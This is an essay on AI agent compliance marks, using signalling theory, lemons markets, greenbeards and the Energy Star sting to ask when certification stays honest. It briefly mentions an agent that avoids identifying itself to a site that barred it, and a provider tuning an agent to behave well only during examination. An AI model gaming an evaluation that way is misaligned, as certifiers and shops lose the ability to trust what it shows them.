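# Can a compliance mark for AI agents stay honest once it becomes valuable?

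## What a mark on an AI agent claims and who stands behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone over several steps, such as buying goods, writing to people or changing files. A compliance mark is a sign, readable by people or machines, that the product carrying it meets a stated set of rules. Household appliances have long carried such marks, and several organisations now want something similar for agents. The mark is useful only while most of the agents that carry it meet the rules, and the temptation to use it without meeting them grows as the mark becomes more valuable.

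An online shop that sells coffee machines receives an order from an AI agent it has never dealt with. The order carries a machine-readable mark whose rules forbid an agent to buy anything its user has not approved. The shop's software has to accept or refuse the order at once. Suppose a good order earns the shop $10, while a bad one, placed with a stolen card or against the user's wishes, costs it $60.

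Refusing every unknown agent is safe, but a shop loses a sale each time it blocks an authorised one. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, AI-driven traffic to US retail websites rose by more than 4,700% in the year to July 2025. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that enters users' Amazon accounts and buys products at their direction. Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise this. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software behind a request, which would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, and an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated the injunction on 4 August, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on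 AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. The ruling concerns one statute at an early stage of one case, but a shop that cannot rely on a court to keep unidentified agents out has more reason to look for signs it can check itself.

### What the shop cannot see

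The shop must decide before the conduct it cares about has happened, or at least before it has come to light. It sees a request, a payment method and a delivery address. The agent's operator also knows what instructions the agent runs on, which tools it can use and how often it has gone wrong. Economists call this an information asymmetry. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of the damage it does, using second-hand cars as the example.

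In Akerlof's model, car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price. At a price p, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This holds at every price, so nobody buys anything. If both sides had the same information and buyers had enough money, trade would add half a unit of value per car on average.

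The shop's equivalent of a price is how it treats agents it cannot tell apart, through extra checks, low spending limits or outright refusal. Careful operators face these restrictions because of losses that careless ones cause. Some of the careful operators give up, so the average agent the shop sees gets worse. Akerlof counted this lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. He also listed institutions that develop in response, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, and licences and diplomas. A compliance mark belongs with the licences and diplomas, which Akerlof said, when discussing schooling, must come from a credible certifying establishment.

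The analogy is loose in one respect, because a car's owner knows the car from driving it, while an agent's operator has only watched the agent in situations that have already come up. Tomorrow the agent may read a web page that contains something new. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that it may be difficult to put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. A mark on an agent can therefore be false even if nobody lied to get it.

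### Identity, disclosure and conduct

Marks on agents make claims of three quite different kinds, and the word "trusted" tends to blur them.

An **identity mark** is a claim about who runs the agent. Payment networks already use one. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe how Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, checks agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. The agent signs each request with a private cryptographic key, and the payment network lists the matching public key in a directory. Cloudflare fetches the public key and checks that the request falls within its stated time window. It then checks that the request's one-time number is new, so that nobody can replay a copied request, and that a tag correctly shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Finally, it verifies the signature. Websites previously sorted agents by their user-agent string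 and network address, both of which an impostor can fake.

If every check passes, the shop knows that the request came from the holder of a registered key, but not whether the user wanted a coffee machine. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* goes somewhat further and states that a request with a valid signature is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". The cryptography supports "authentic" and "unaltered", but "trustworthy" depends on how carefully Visa chose whom to register. A merchant reading quickly could mistake an identity mark for a promise about behaviour.

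Identity does help with conduct indirectly. Chan and colleagues compare it to a licence plate: a counterparty may be more willing to deal with an agent if somebody will answer for the harm it does, and an intermediary can keep the name confidential until someone has a good reason to ask for it. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, goes further in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He asks for proof of who deployed the agent, a defined limit on what its user has authorised, and a way for the user to withdraw that authority. These requirements concern permission. If the payment system itself enforces a $200 limit, the shop doesn't need to trust the agent to respect it, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing within that limit.

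A **disclosure label** is a statement that the speaker or author is an AI. Some statutes now require bots to carry one. Like an identity mark, it is true or false at the moment the shop reads it, but it may harm the agent that carries it. Amazon, for example, wanted the Comet assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. Nobody has much reason to forge a label that gets them turned away, so the cheating to expect is leaving the label off.

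A **conduct mark**, which the coffee shop's agent carries, is a claim about how the agent behaves. Chan and colleagues, who call this "certification", suggest claims such as which tools an agent can reach, how much autonomy it has, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. An examiner can confirm some of these on the day of the examination, but the shop needs them to hold during its own transaction, weeks or months later and perhaps after the operator has changed the agent. Chan and colleagues note that claims about future behaviour may go out of date as an agent continues to operate. The conduct mark is the only one of the three kinds of mark that contains a forecast, and the shop learns whether the forecast was correct only after the goods have left the warehouse.

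### The chain behind the mark

A conduct mark reaches the shop through a chain of parties, each of which relies on work done by another.

| Party | Part in the scheme | In the coffee-machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | Sets the rules and the procedure for showing that a bearer meets them | A standards body, a regulator or a trade association |
| Bearer | Carries the mark and gains from it | The purchasing agent, and the firm that runs it |
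| Certifier | Examines the bearer and grants the mark | An audit firm or testing laboratory |
| Accreditor | Recognises the certifier as competent and impartial | A national accreditation body |
| Reader | Acts on the mark | The shop, or software working for it |
| Enforcer | Withdraws false marks and penalises their use | The rule-writer, a regulator or a court |

Real schemes seldom keep the six separate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists certifiers, purchasing agencies, regulators and consumer organisations among the bodies that can own a scheme. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, requires certain products to meet safety requirements and also recognises and audits the private laboratories that assess them. The Federal Communications Commission approves private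 certifiers for radio transmitters and requires them to take samples of certified products from suppliers or the market, test them and report to the commission every year. In an agent scheme without a similar duty, nobody would check the agents after certification.

Accreditors, at the top of the chain, assess certifiers against an international standard, but Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them. Accreditors from different countries also review one another, which provides some check, though the reviewers are peers rather than outsiders.

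The reader of a mark may also be software rather than a person. A shopper who sees a label on a refrigerator can hesitate, look up the maker or ask a friend. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a website automatically admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. That setting responds to an identity mark, but a shop could treat a conduct mark the same way, and one rule would then decide thousands of orders that no person reviews. This would make the mark much more valuable to everyone who carries it, including those who should not have it.

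### Three levels of assurance

How far a mark can be trusted depends partly on who made the claim. In a **self-declaration**, the firm decides that it meets the rules and applies the mark itself. It may have run thorough tests or paid a laboratory for them, but the firm alone makes the claim. According to Carnahan and Phelps, schemes generally accept self-declaration when the consequences of a false claim are low, when suitable penalties exist, or when someone can take the offending products off the market. The first condition might cover an agent that reorders printer paper, but it would not cover one that moves a customer's savings.

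Under **outside certification**, a body independent of both the firm and its customers examines the evidence and issues the certificate. The supplier may still do the testing and inspection, according to the table in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, but it cannot certify itself. Under **accredited certification**, another outside body has also examined the certifier. ISO, the international standards organisation, advises firms that accreditation is not compulsory and that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so anyone who reads "ISO certified" on a website still has to find out which company issued the certificate and whether that company is accredited.

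The three levels rank independence, not how much of the agent anyone examined, and an accredited certifier can correctly apply a narrow standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord, from which a buyer learns nothing about the heating element. Certificates for management systems have a similar limit because they cover how a firm runs its affairs. A firm may follow its documented procedures for releasing agents and still release one that spends its users' money badly. The exact scope of the certificate (which agent, model version, tools and uses) can matter more to the shop than its level.

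### Who wants such marks in 2026

On 9 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. ITU (2026) plans for the group to produce common definitions, trust frameworks and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of agents, and has scheduled meetings for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027. On the group's page, ITU writes that "identity alone is insufficient" and that the core question is whether, and under what conditions, an agent "should be trusted to act". This is the same distinction as the one between identity marks and conduct marks. The work is at an early stage, since a focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*).

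Consumer advocates have a different worry, that a shopping agent may quietly serve a vendor or platform instead of its user. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and the GliaNet Alliance, which promotes a pledge of fiduciary duty for technology firms, held a workshop on "loyal" agents in New York on 17 September 2025 (GliaNet Alliance, 2025). Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* summarises the workshop and records more open questions than answers. Participants disagreed over whether loyalty means doing no harm or actively advancing the user's interests, and over whether a mark should have three tiers or a single pass line. They also considered whether Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association or a movement modelled on B Corps could credibly certify agents. The programme for NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance's June workshop,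 *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (2026), included a Consumer Reports talk on evaluating agents' behaviour and another on a benchmark for loyalty. In their joint *Loyal Agents* project, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports plan to build an open rating service and to test loyalty in sandboxes, with language models as judges.

The most developed argument for outside certification covers AI systems in general. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the Digital Trust Council, applies Akerlof's reasoning to argue that buyers cannot tell a firm that spends heavily on safety from one that merely uses the same marketing language, so they discount both. Investors have the same trouble. In a survey it cites of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed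 financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject. The paper compares ten existing instruments, from the EU's AI Act to corporate toolkits, and rates only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, as strong at signalling to the market. It proposes that law should set minimum requirements, standards should turn them into specifications, and independent certifiers should verify compliance with the standards. It also concedes that industry can capture certifiers, and calls for public-interest governance and periodic checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

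Papakonstantinou and colleagues take most seriously the objection that buyers may not care about a certificate. They propose building it into procurement rules, insurance prices, investors' checks and regulation. That would probably make firms want the mark, including firms that do not deserve it, but the paper contains much less about those firms. The problem is no longer hypothetical, because certificates for agents, including AIUC-1, are already on sale.

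Let V be the value of the mark, meaning what a bearer gains from carrying it. Call a bearer honest if it meets the rules, whatever its operator believes, and let h be the share of bearers that are honest. If honest bearers always place good orders and the others always place bad ones, the coffee shop expects to make 10h − 60(1 − h) dollars on each marked order. That is positive only when h is above 6/7, or about 86%. Above that share, the shop gains by admitting marked agents, and V rises as more shops admit them. The effort of faking the mark and the expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of being caught) need not rise with it. If enough agents that don't meet the rules then take the mark, h drops below 86% and the shop should stop relying on it, even though the honest bearers have paid for it and still meet every rule. The question for any proposed mark is therefore whether h stays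 high enough as V rises, and signalling theory can state exactly the conditions on which the answer depends.

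## When a signal stays honest as its value rises

An employer hiring a stranger has much the same problem as the coffee shop, because it must offer a wage before seeing any work. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked when an employer can infer something about an applicant's ability from their education, even if the courses teach nothing the job requires. The same reasoning applies to a mark that firms want whether or not they deserve it.

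### Diplomas and the pay gap

The lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* describe a version with two kinds of worker, one producing 1 unit of output and the other 2. Schooling of length y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* includes psychic costs as well as monetary ones in its treatment of the model, so the difference in cost may simply be that some people find studying harder.

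Employers can see schooling but not productivity, so they pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling short of y* or beyond it earns nothing extra, so each worker chooses either y* or none. Reaching y* raises anyone's wage by 1. A less productive worker gets no schooling if y* is more than 1, and a more productive worker gets y* if y*/2 is less than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and employers who expected schooling to indicate productivity turn out to be right.

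Economists call this a **separating equilibrium**. It is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing only their own behavior, and it is separating because the two kinds send different signals. In a **pooling equilibrium**, both kinds send the same signal, so the employer learns nothing from it.

If the pay gap grows so that the diploma raises the wage by V instead of 1, the bar has to lie between V and 2V. A bar of 1.5 works when V is 1. When V reaches 2, a less productive worker can spend 1.5 on schooling to gain 2, and so studies too. The diploma then no longer separates the two kinds of worker, even though the courses and the students haven't changed. Employers could restore the separation by raising the bar to 3, but the more productive workers would then pay 1.5 for their schooling instead of 0.75, and employers would learn no more than they did when V was 1.

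Even a signal that works can be wasteful. Suppose half the workers are of each kind. Without diplomas, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a diploma bar of 1.5, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for school, so both kinds are worse off. David Autor, in lecture notes on Spence's paper, concludes more generally that people can profit from disclosing information whose value to society is less than the cost of conveying it. The coffee shop's case is more favourable, because a mark that lets it accept good orders it would otherwise refuse creates trade as well as moving money around. But the diploma example still gives a reason not to judge a mark by how much its bearers spend on it.

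### Peacocks and sparrows

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden only a strong bird can bear. This is the **handicap principle**. Zahavi thought it was "applicable to all communication systems", according to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review of the idea, and extended it to language, art and even signals between cells.

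Zahavi's idea remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) uses a compact version of it. A male of quality a, between 0.2 and 0.8, grows an ornament of size s, which multiplies his fitness by a to the power s. Increasing the ornament from size 1 to size 2 cuts the best male's multiplier by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64, and the worst male's by four fifths, from 0.2 to 0.04. Females favour males according to the quality they infer. If the worst male grows no ornament, then in the honest solution the best male grows one of size about 0.59, which lowers his fitness by about 12%. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

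Lachmann and colleagues showed that honest signals don't always have to be costly, so a trustworthy compliance mark may not have to be expensive for honest firms. In their simplest example, a signal costs nothing up to the signaller's true quality and kills anyone who exaggerates, so everybody signals truthfully. The example is deliberately extreme, but a smooth cost curve that is nearly flat up to the truth and rises steeply beyond it has almost the same effect. With such a curve in Grafen's game, honest males lose less than about 1%. Grafen had found a substantial cost because he assumed one particular formula for it.

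Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalised the point. In their model a signaller asks for an amount z of some resource, and ẑ is the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew the signaller's quality. Let B(ẑ) be the signaller's benefit from receiving ẑ. Where costs and benefits simply add up, every honest system gives the signaller a total payoff which, close to ẑ, is

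B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

with ε greater than zero. The last term makes any request other than ẑ a mistake. D is whatever the signal itself costs or brings an honest signaller. Changing D moves the whole curve up or down but leaves its peak at ẑ, so an honest signal can be costly, free or even profitable to send. Számadó and colleagues trace Grafen's conclusion to two extra assumptions, that stronger signals always cost more and that the weakest signaller sends nothing and pays nothing. They also warn that the existence of an honest equilibrium is no guarantee that anyone will reach it.

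An experiment in Budapest supports both the result and the warning. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), 196 students played 20-round games in which a sender of high or low quality picked one of two symbols and a receiver decided whether to hand over a resource worth 1,200 forints to the sender. When the stronger symbol cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders only 200, 71% of signals were honest. The share was 56% when the extra cost was 1,500 for everyone, and 49% when the two symbols cost the same. It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger symbol, got it free or received 100 for using it. Even with the right incentives, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger symbol by the last rounds, and receivers made the correct decision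 58% of the time. Shops might likewise take years to learn what a compliance mark for agents means, even if the scheme's penalties are well chosen.

The harm that cheating does to the cheater, then, keeps a signal honest, and it can arise in two ways. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili 2025) reserves the word **handicap** for harm that comes from producing the signal, such as the burden of growing the tail. A **deterrent** is harm that others inflict on a deceiver afterwards, and it counts as one only if it outweighs what the deceiver stood to gain. The standard example of a deterrent involves the dark throat patch of male sparrows, a badge of fighting ability that takes almost nothing to grow. Other sparrows attack birds whose badges exaggerate. Lachmann and colleagues explain the difference between handicaps and deterrents by what the receiver can check. A sparrow can test a badge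 by coming closer or starting a fight, but a peahen will learn about a male's genes only from her chicks, long after she has chosen.

Deterrents may also last longer. When a signal takes effort or resources to produce, signallers keep looking for easier ways to send it, and Lachmann and colleagues note that a series of such innovations can undermine the signal. Receivers control a deterrent and have little reason to weaken it. For an agent mark, this favours penalties over a test that is hard to pass, since developers will look for easier ways to pass it.

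Defenders of costly signalling still have good arguments. Economists use the term for any model with a cost in it, and Spence never claimed that honest signallers must bear a handicap. Lachmann and colleagues also accept that real cost curves often cannot take the shape that would spare honest signallers the cost. If the main cost of a chick's begging is that it attracts predators, for example, that cost is the same whether the chick is hungry or full, so honest begging has to be costly. They expect people to use costly signals in one-off encounters, about qualities nobody can verify, and wherever the gain from deceit exceeds the expected punishment. Without an inspector, an order from an unknown shopping agent can meet all three conditions. The shop may never deal with the agent again, the conduct mark contains a forecast that the shop cannot check in time, and the mark may be worth far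 more than any likely fine.

### Two conditions for an honest mark

The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to carry a conduct mark. Let V be the value of the mark, c the cost of complying with its rules, f the cost of faking compliance, q the chance that a firm faking compliance is caught, and F the penalty it then pays in addition to losing V. A firm that stays out of the scheme gets nothing, a firm that complies gets V − c, and a firm that fakes compliance can expect (1 − q)V − f − qF.

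A firm that cannot comply has only two options. It stays out if faking doesn't pay:

(1 − q)V ≤ f + qF

Call this the **stay-out condition**. The right-hand side is the cost of cheating, with f as the handicap and qF as the deterrent. A firm that can comply must also prefer complying to faking, which it does if

c ≤ f + q(V + F)

This is the **compliance condition**. V must also be at least c, or such a firm would rather have no mark. A rising V makes the stay-out condition harder to meet, because the gain from an undetected fake grows while f, q and F stay the same. It makes the compliance condition easier to meet, because a capable firm that cuts corners has more to lose.

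If c = 30, f = 5, q = 0.1 and F = 500, with money in thousands of dollars, the compliance condition becomes 30 ≤ 55 + 0.1V, which is always true. The stay-out condition becomes 0.9V ≤ 55, which holds only up to V ≈ 61. The mark is therefore honest for V between 30 and about 61. Below that range no honest firm wants it, and above it every firm that cannot comply wants to fake it.

If the mark's value climbs to 200, the penalty has to rise from 500 to at least 1,750 to keep those firms out. Alternatively, the chance of detection has to rise from 0.1 to at least 0.28. At higher values the demands become severe:

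| Value of the mark, V | Penalty needed if q stays at 0.1 | Chance of detection needed if F stays at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 500 | 10% |
| 100 | 850 | 16% |
| 200 | 1,750 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 8,950 | 66% |

If cheating has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, deterring it takes nine more dollars of penalty for each dollar the mark gains in value. A small firm may be unable to pay that much. Whether real schemes impose penalties this large is an empirical question.

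Above the ceiling of 61, the firms that fake are those that cannot comply or can do so only at great expense. The firm with c = 30 still complies at any value. A higher V also persuades some firms with higher costs to comply, but its effect is small. When V more than triples, from 61 to 200, the highest compliance cost a firm will bear before it prefers to fake or stay out rises only from about 61 to 75, and most of the added value makes faking more attractive.

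#### Paying with a fee instead

In this example, an expensive mark would stay honest even where detection and penalties cannot rise, as defenders of costly signalling could argue. Suppose V is 200 and the scheme charges every bearer, honest or not, a fee of 125. A cheat now expects 180 from the mark, but pays 130 for the fake and the fee and faces an expected penalty of 50, so it gains nothing. An honest firm keeps 45 after the fee and its compliance costs. The same fee hurts the cheat more because the cheat might lose the mark.

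The fee is expensive, though. Raising the penalty to 1,750 would exclude the same cheats and leave each honest firm with 170. The fee also works only if cheats have to pay it, and someone who copies the badge from a website doesn't. With no detection at all, a flat fee adds the same amount to the cost of complying and the cost of faking, so if a mark is cheaper to fake than to earn, the fee cannot make it honest. And if the fee goes to the certifier, the certifier has a reason to want more customers.

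#### Mistaken accusations

Heavy penalties can drive honest firms to give up the mark if inspectors make mistakes. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if sparrows misread one another's badges, harmful fights break out even when every badge is honest. Similarly, if an inspector wrongly condemns a compliant firm with probability e, the firm expects to lose e(V + F). At V = 200, with a penalty of 1,750 and 10% detection, honest firms give up the mark once e exceeds about 9%. With a penalty of 500 and 28% detection, they keep it until e exceeds about 24%.

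Both arrangements deter the same cheats, but with better detection honest firms can tolerate many more errors by the inspector. This is a reason to spend money on finding false marks before raising the fines, provided the inspector finds more of them by looking harder and not by condemning firms on weaker evidence.

All these figures assume a fixed q. In practice, a firm may spend some of V to lower q by hiding evidence or bribing the certifier, and a more valuable mark gives it more to spend. Rivals who watch for false marks would raise q. The ceiling of 61 is best read as an illustration of how quickly a rise in value can make a fixed system of checks inadequate.

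### What the shop should believe

The shop sees the mark but not c, f, q or F, and it needs to know how likely an agent with the mark is to be compliant. That likelihood depends on how many agents comply and how many of the others fake the mark.

Suppose 60% of all agents comply and every one of them carries the mark. If a share x of the remaining 40% fake it, the chance that a marked agent is compliant is

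0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x)

If 5% of the non-compliant agents fake the mark, a marked agent is compliant with probability 97%. If half of them fake it, the probability falls to 75%. If all of them do, it falls to 60%, which is what the shop would have assumed without the mark. Compliant and non-compliant agents then all carry the mark, which makes it a pooling signal, even though the compliant ones still deserve it.

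The coffee shop breaks even when about 86% of marked agents comply, so it can rely on the mark as long as no more than a quarter of non-compliant agents carry it. If only 20% of all agents complied, that limit would fall to about 4%. A new scheme in a market where few agents yet meet its rules therefore needs much stricter policing than an established one, even though it is likely to have less money and experience.

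If every compliant agent carries the mark, an unmarked agent must be non-compliant, and a sensible shop will refuse it. Wide adoption therefore puts unmarked agents at a greater disadvantage, which raises V and brings the stay-out condition closer to failing.

### Marks that are partly honest

Once V passes the ceiling, the mark may still survive in a **hybrid equilibrium**, in which some cheats carry it and readers trust it only some of the time. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study this equilibrium in a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith devised. A chick is either needy or healthy and can beg, which does it a little harm. The parent wants to feed only a needy chick but cannot tell which kind it has. When begging does too little harm to deter healthy chicks, full honesty is impossible.

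If parents feed every begging chick, healthy chicks beg as well. If every chick begs, parents do better to ignore begging. If parents ignore it, begging wastes effort, so chicks stop and the cycle starts again. There is one equilibrium, in which needy chicks always beg, healthy ones sometimes beg, and parents respond to only some of the begging.

The coffee shop example settles at a similar resting point. Suppose the mark would be worth 200 if every shop trusted it, 60% of agents comply, and the penalty and detection rate are unchanged. Shops lose money on marked orders and become stricter when more than a quarter of non-compliant agents fake the mark, and they profit and relax when fewer do, so the faking rate settles at a quarter. A cheat is indifferent between faking the mark and staying out when the mark is worth about 61 in practice, which happens when shops accept roughly 31% of the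 marked orders they could accept.

So the mark survives and is still informative, since 86% of marked agents are compliant instead of 60%. But honest firms earn 31 from it after compliance costs, compared with 170 if the mark were fully trusted. The shops make nothing on average from accepting marked orders. Distrust has lowered the mark's value to what its policing can support, and honest firms bear most of the loss.

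To compare how easily the different outcomes arise, Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of a game in which chicks had two signals, only one of which reduced their fitness enough to support complete honesty. For each version they started simulated populations from different mixtures of strategies and let the more successful strategies spread. In the vast majority of versions, the partly honest outcome was more likely than complete honesty. It became unlikely only when the other signal barely reduced fitness, since the partly honest outcome then lies very close to one where parents ignore all begging.

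These simulations model animals, with parameters drawn at random, and firms can plan in ways that chicks cannot. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a mark must be either free of fakes or worthless. A scheme may be stable with a steady minority of false bearers. That share may also keep rising and falling, because populations that contain only the four strategies of the chase circle the resting point without reaching it. Shops might then trust a mark and find few fakes for a while, then face a wave of them even though the rules haven't changed.

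### When bearers reward each other

So far, the shop has rewarded agents for carrying the mark but has not carried one itself. Agents that carry the mark may also reward each other. Two purchasing agents with the same mark might share price information, or each might refrain from exploiting a mistake in the other's offer. Each agent is then entitled to favours from others that carry the mark and obliged to return them.

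Evolutionary biologists call this arrangement a **greenbeard**, after a thought experiment by William Hamilton that Richard Dawkins developed and named in *The Selfish Gene*. *Selfish genetic elements* describes a greenbeard gene as one that gives its carrier a visible label, such as a green beard, lets the carrier recognise the label on others, and makes the carrier help others that have it. Such a gene could spread among strangers because its carriers help others that carry copies of it.

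The weakness is that a mutant can grow the beard but help nobody. It receives every favour and returns none, so natural selection favours it, as *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains. Biologists call these cheats falsebeards. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* argues that they should make altruism based on a label short-lived. In the terms used above, a falsebeard has an f near zero and faces no penalty, so the ceiling on V is also near zero, and almost any favour will attract cheats.

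Mutual favours create a problem that the coffee shop doesn't have, because V grows as the scheme succeeds. The more honest bearers there are, the more often a bearer meets someone who will help it. An agent mark of this type could work well among a few dozen early members and fail once thousands of agents honour it, even if nobody relaxes the rules.

Real greenbeards exist, and the best-defended ones suggest what a more durable mark would need. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes *gsf2*, a gene whose protein makes yeast cells clump together. Clumping slows the cells' growth in normal conditions but protects them from acid and other stresses. Cells without the gene can cheat by joining the clumps, and carriers reach lower densities when such cells are mixed in. But the cheats don't take over. In a culture that began half and half, carriers made up more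 than 80% of the cells in the clumps after 36 hours and less than 20% of the free-floating cells. When Wu and Han started with one cheat for every hundred carriers, the cheats' share stayed at about 1% in normal conditions and fell under acid stress.

The yeast is hard to cheat because the protein that identifies a cell to its neighbours also holds the clump together, so a cell cannot stop helping and keep the label. Slime moulds instead use two proteins, a signal and its receptor. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked the receptor. The mutants produced more spores, which reproduce, while the normal cells contributed more to the stalk, whose cells die.

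An agent can usually display a badge without behaving well, because the file that displays the mark is separate from the software that controls the agent's behavior. A spending limit that the payment system enforces is harder to fake, because an agent cannot display a working limit and also exceed it. Few rules of conduct can be enforced this way.

### Sorting agents by the cost of compliance

In July 2026 Zhang and Xu, in *Delegation Rights*, applied a separating argument directly to AI agents. Zhang and Xu ask whether the platform, the user, or a certification scheme should decide if an agent may operate inside a user's account on a platform. Under certification, the certificate is valuable because an agent that meets a published risk standard gains protected access, which means the platform may not turn it away merely for being automated. The platform may still refuse an agent that fails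 the standard.

In the model, an agent's provider reduces risk by investing in the agent's capability and safeguards. With Zhang and Xu's illustrative values, a standard that requires halving the initial risk takes an investment of 0.5, and one that requires cutting it to a third takes 1. Because costs rise with the square of the investment, the stricter standard costs four times as much. Providers differ in efficiency, and one that is twice as efficient as another pays half as much to meet either standard. As long as the net gain from certification rises with efficiency, providers above a cutoff certify their agents and those below it do not, which is Spence's result with safeguards in place of schooling.

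The version of Zhang and Xu's model that produces the cutoff assumes that the certifier observes an agent's risk correctly, so no provider can fake. Under that assumption, a more valuable certificate attracts more providers, all of which meet the standard. Zhang and Xu also consider a certifier whose reading contains a random error, and conclude that some unsafe agents will gain protected access and some safe ones will be refused it. They call for monitoring, liability and suspension to deal with the unsafe agents, and for appeals and reviews to help the safe ones. Deception differs from random error because a provider that tunes its agent to behave well only during the examination produces errors that all favour the provider. A higher V gives providers more reason to try this.

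Zhang and Xu add that the sorting result is useful only if the standard reflects genuine risk. Certification can become a barrier to entry if the standard is needlessly expensive, opaque or discriminatory, or if the platform controls it without review. Such a standard raises c for honest firms and adds nothing to the cost of cheating. It would still sort providers, but by compliance budget, so a small firm with a careful agent could fall below the cutoff.

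## Marks that firms award to themselves

A small firm with a careful agent avoids most of the cost of certification if the scheme lets it award the mark to itself. Much of European product safety works this way. If the coffee shop sells in the European Union, its machines carry the letters CE, but usually no outside body has examined them. The manufacturer works out which EU laws apply to the machine and checks whether it meets them, normally by testing it to a published standard. It collects the drawings, risk analysis and test results in a technical file, signs a declaration that the machine complies, and prints the mark on it. National inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, may later take a machine from a shop, test it and demand the file. Some riskier products, including many medical devices, also need a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor that a national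 government has approved.

A dishonest manufacturer can print the mark without doing any of the required work. Faking it therefore costs almost nothing, and the mark's honesty depends on how often inspectors check and how much the manufacturer loses if caught. Two American programmes that relied on firms' own word show what can happen when checks are rare and firms lose little if caught.

### Energy Star's invented products

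Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers, and in most product categories the manufacturer reported its own figures. The label was valuable because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products or ones that met a similar federal standard, and a stimulus law had just set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on labelled appliances.

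The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, applied for the Energy Star label for products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers that consisted only of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before any of their products had qualified. The investigators then submitted 20 products. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

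One of the 15 products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme's officials said the energy figures were plausible and that probably nobody had read the description. Another was an air cleaner, shown on the fake firm's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. When the investigators claimed a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the list, an official emailed to ask whether the figure was right. They replied that it was, and the dehumidifier qualified. Real companies then tried to buy from the fake ones, and one asked to place large recurring orders for a power adapter because it had found the supplier on Energy Star's website.

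The test also allows a small comparison of self-declaration and outside checks. Four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an outside body. Officials insisted on it for a ventilating fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. They certified an air cleaner after accepting an email in which the firm vouched for itself. The fourth product, a string of lights, got no answer. Of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation, Energy Star certified 14 and did not answer on two. So every fake that received a decision was certified unless officials insisted on outside confirmation. Two rejections are very few, but the air cleaner suggests that requiring an outside test achieves little if nobody contacts the laboratory.

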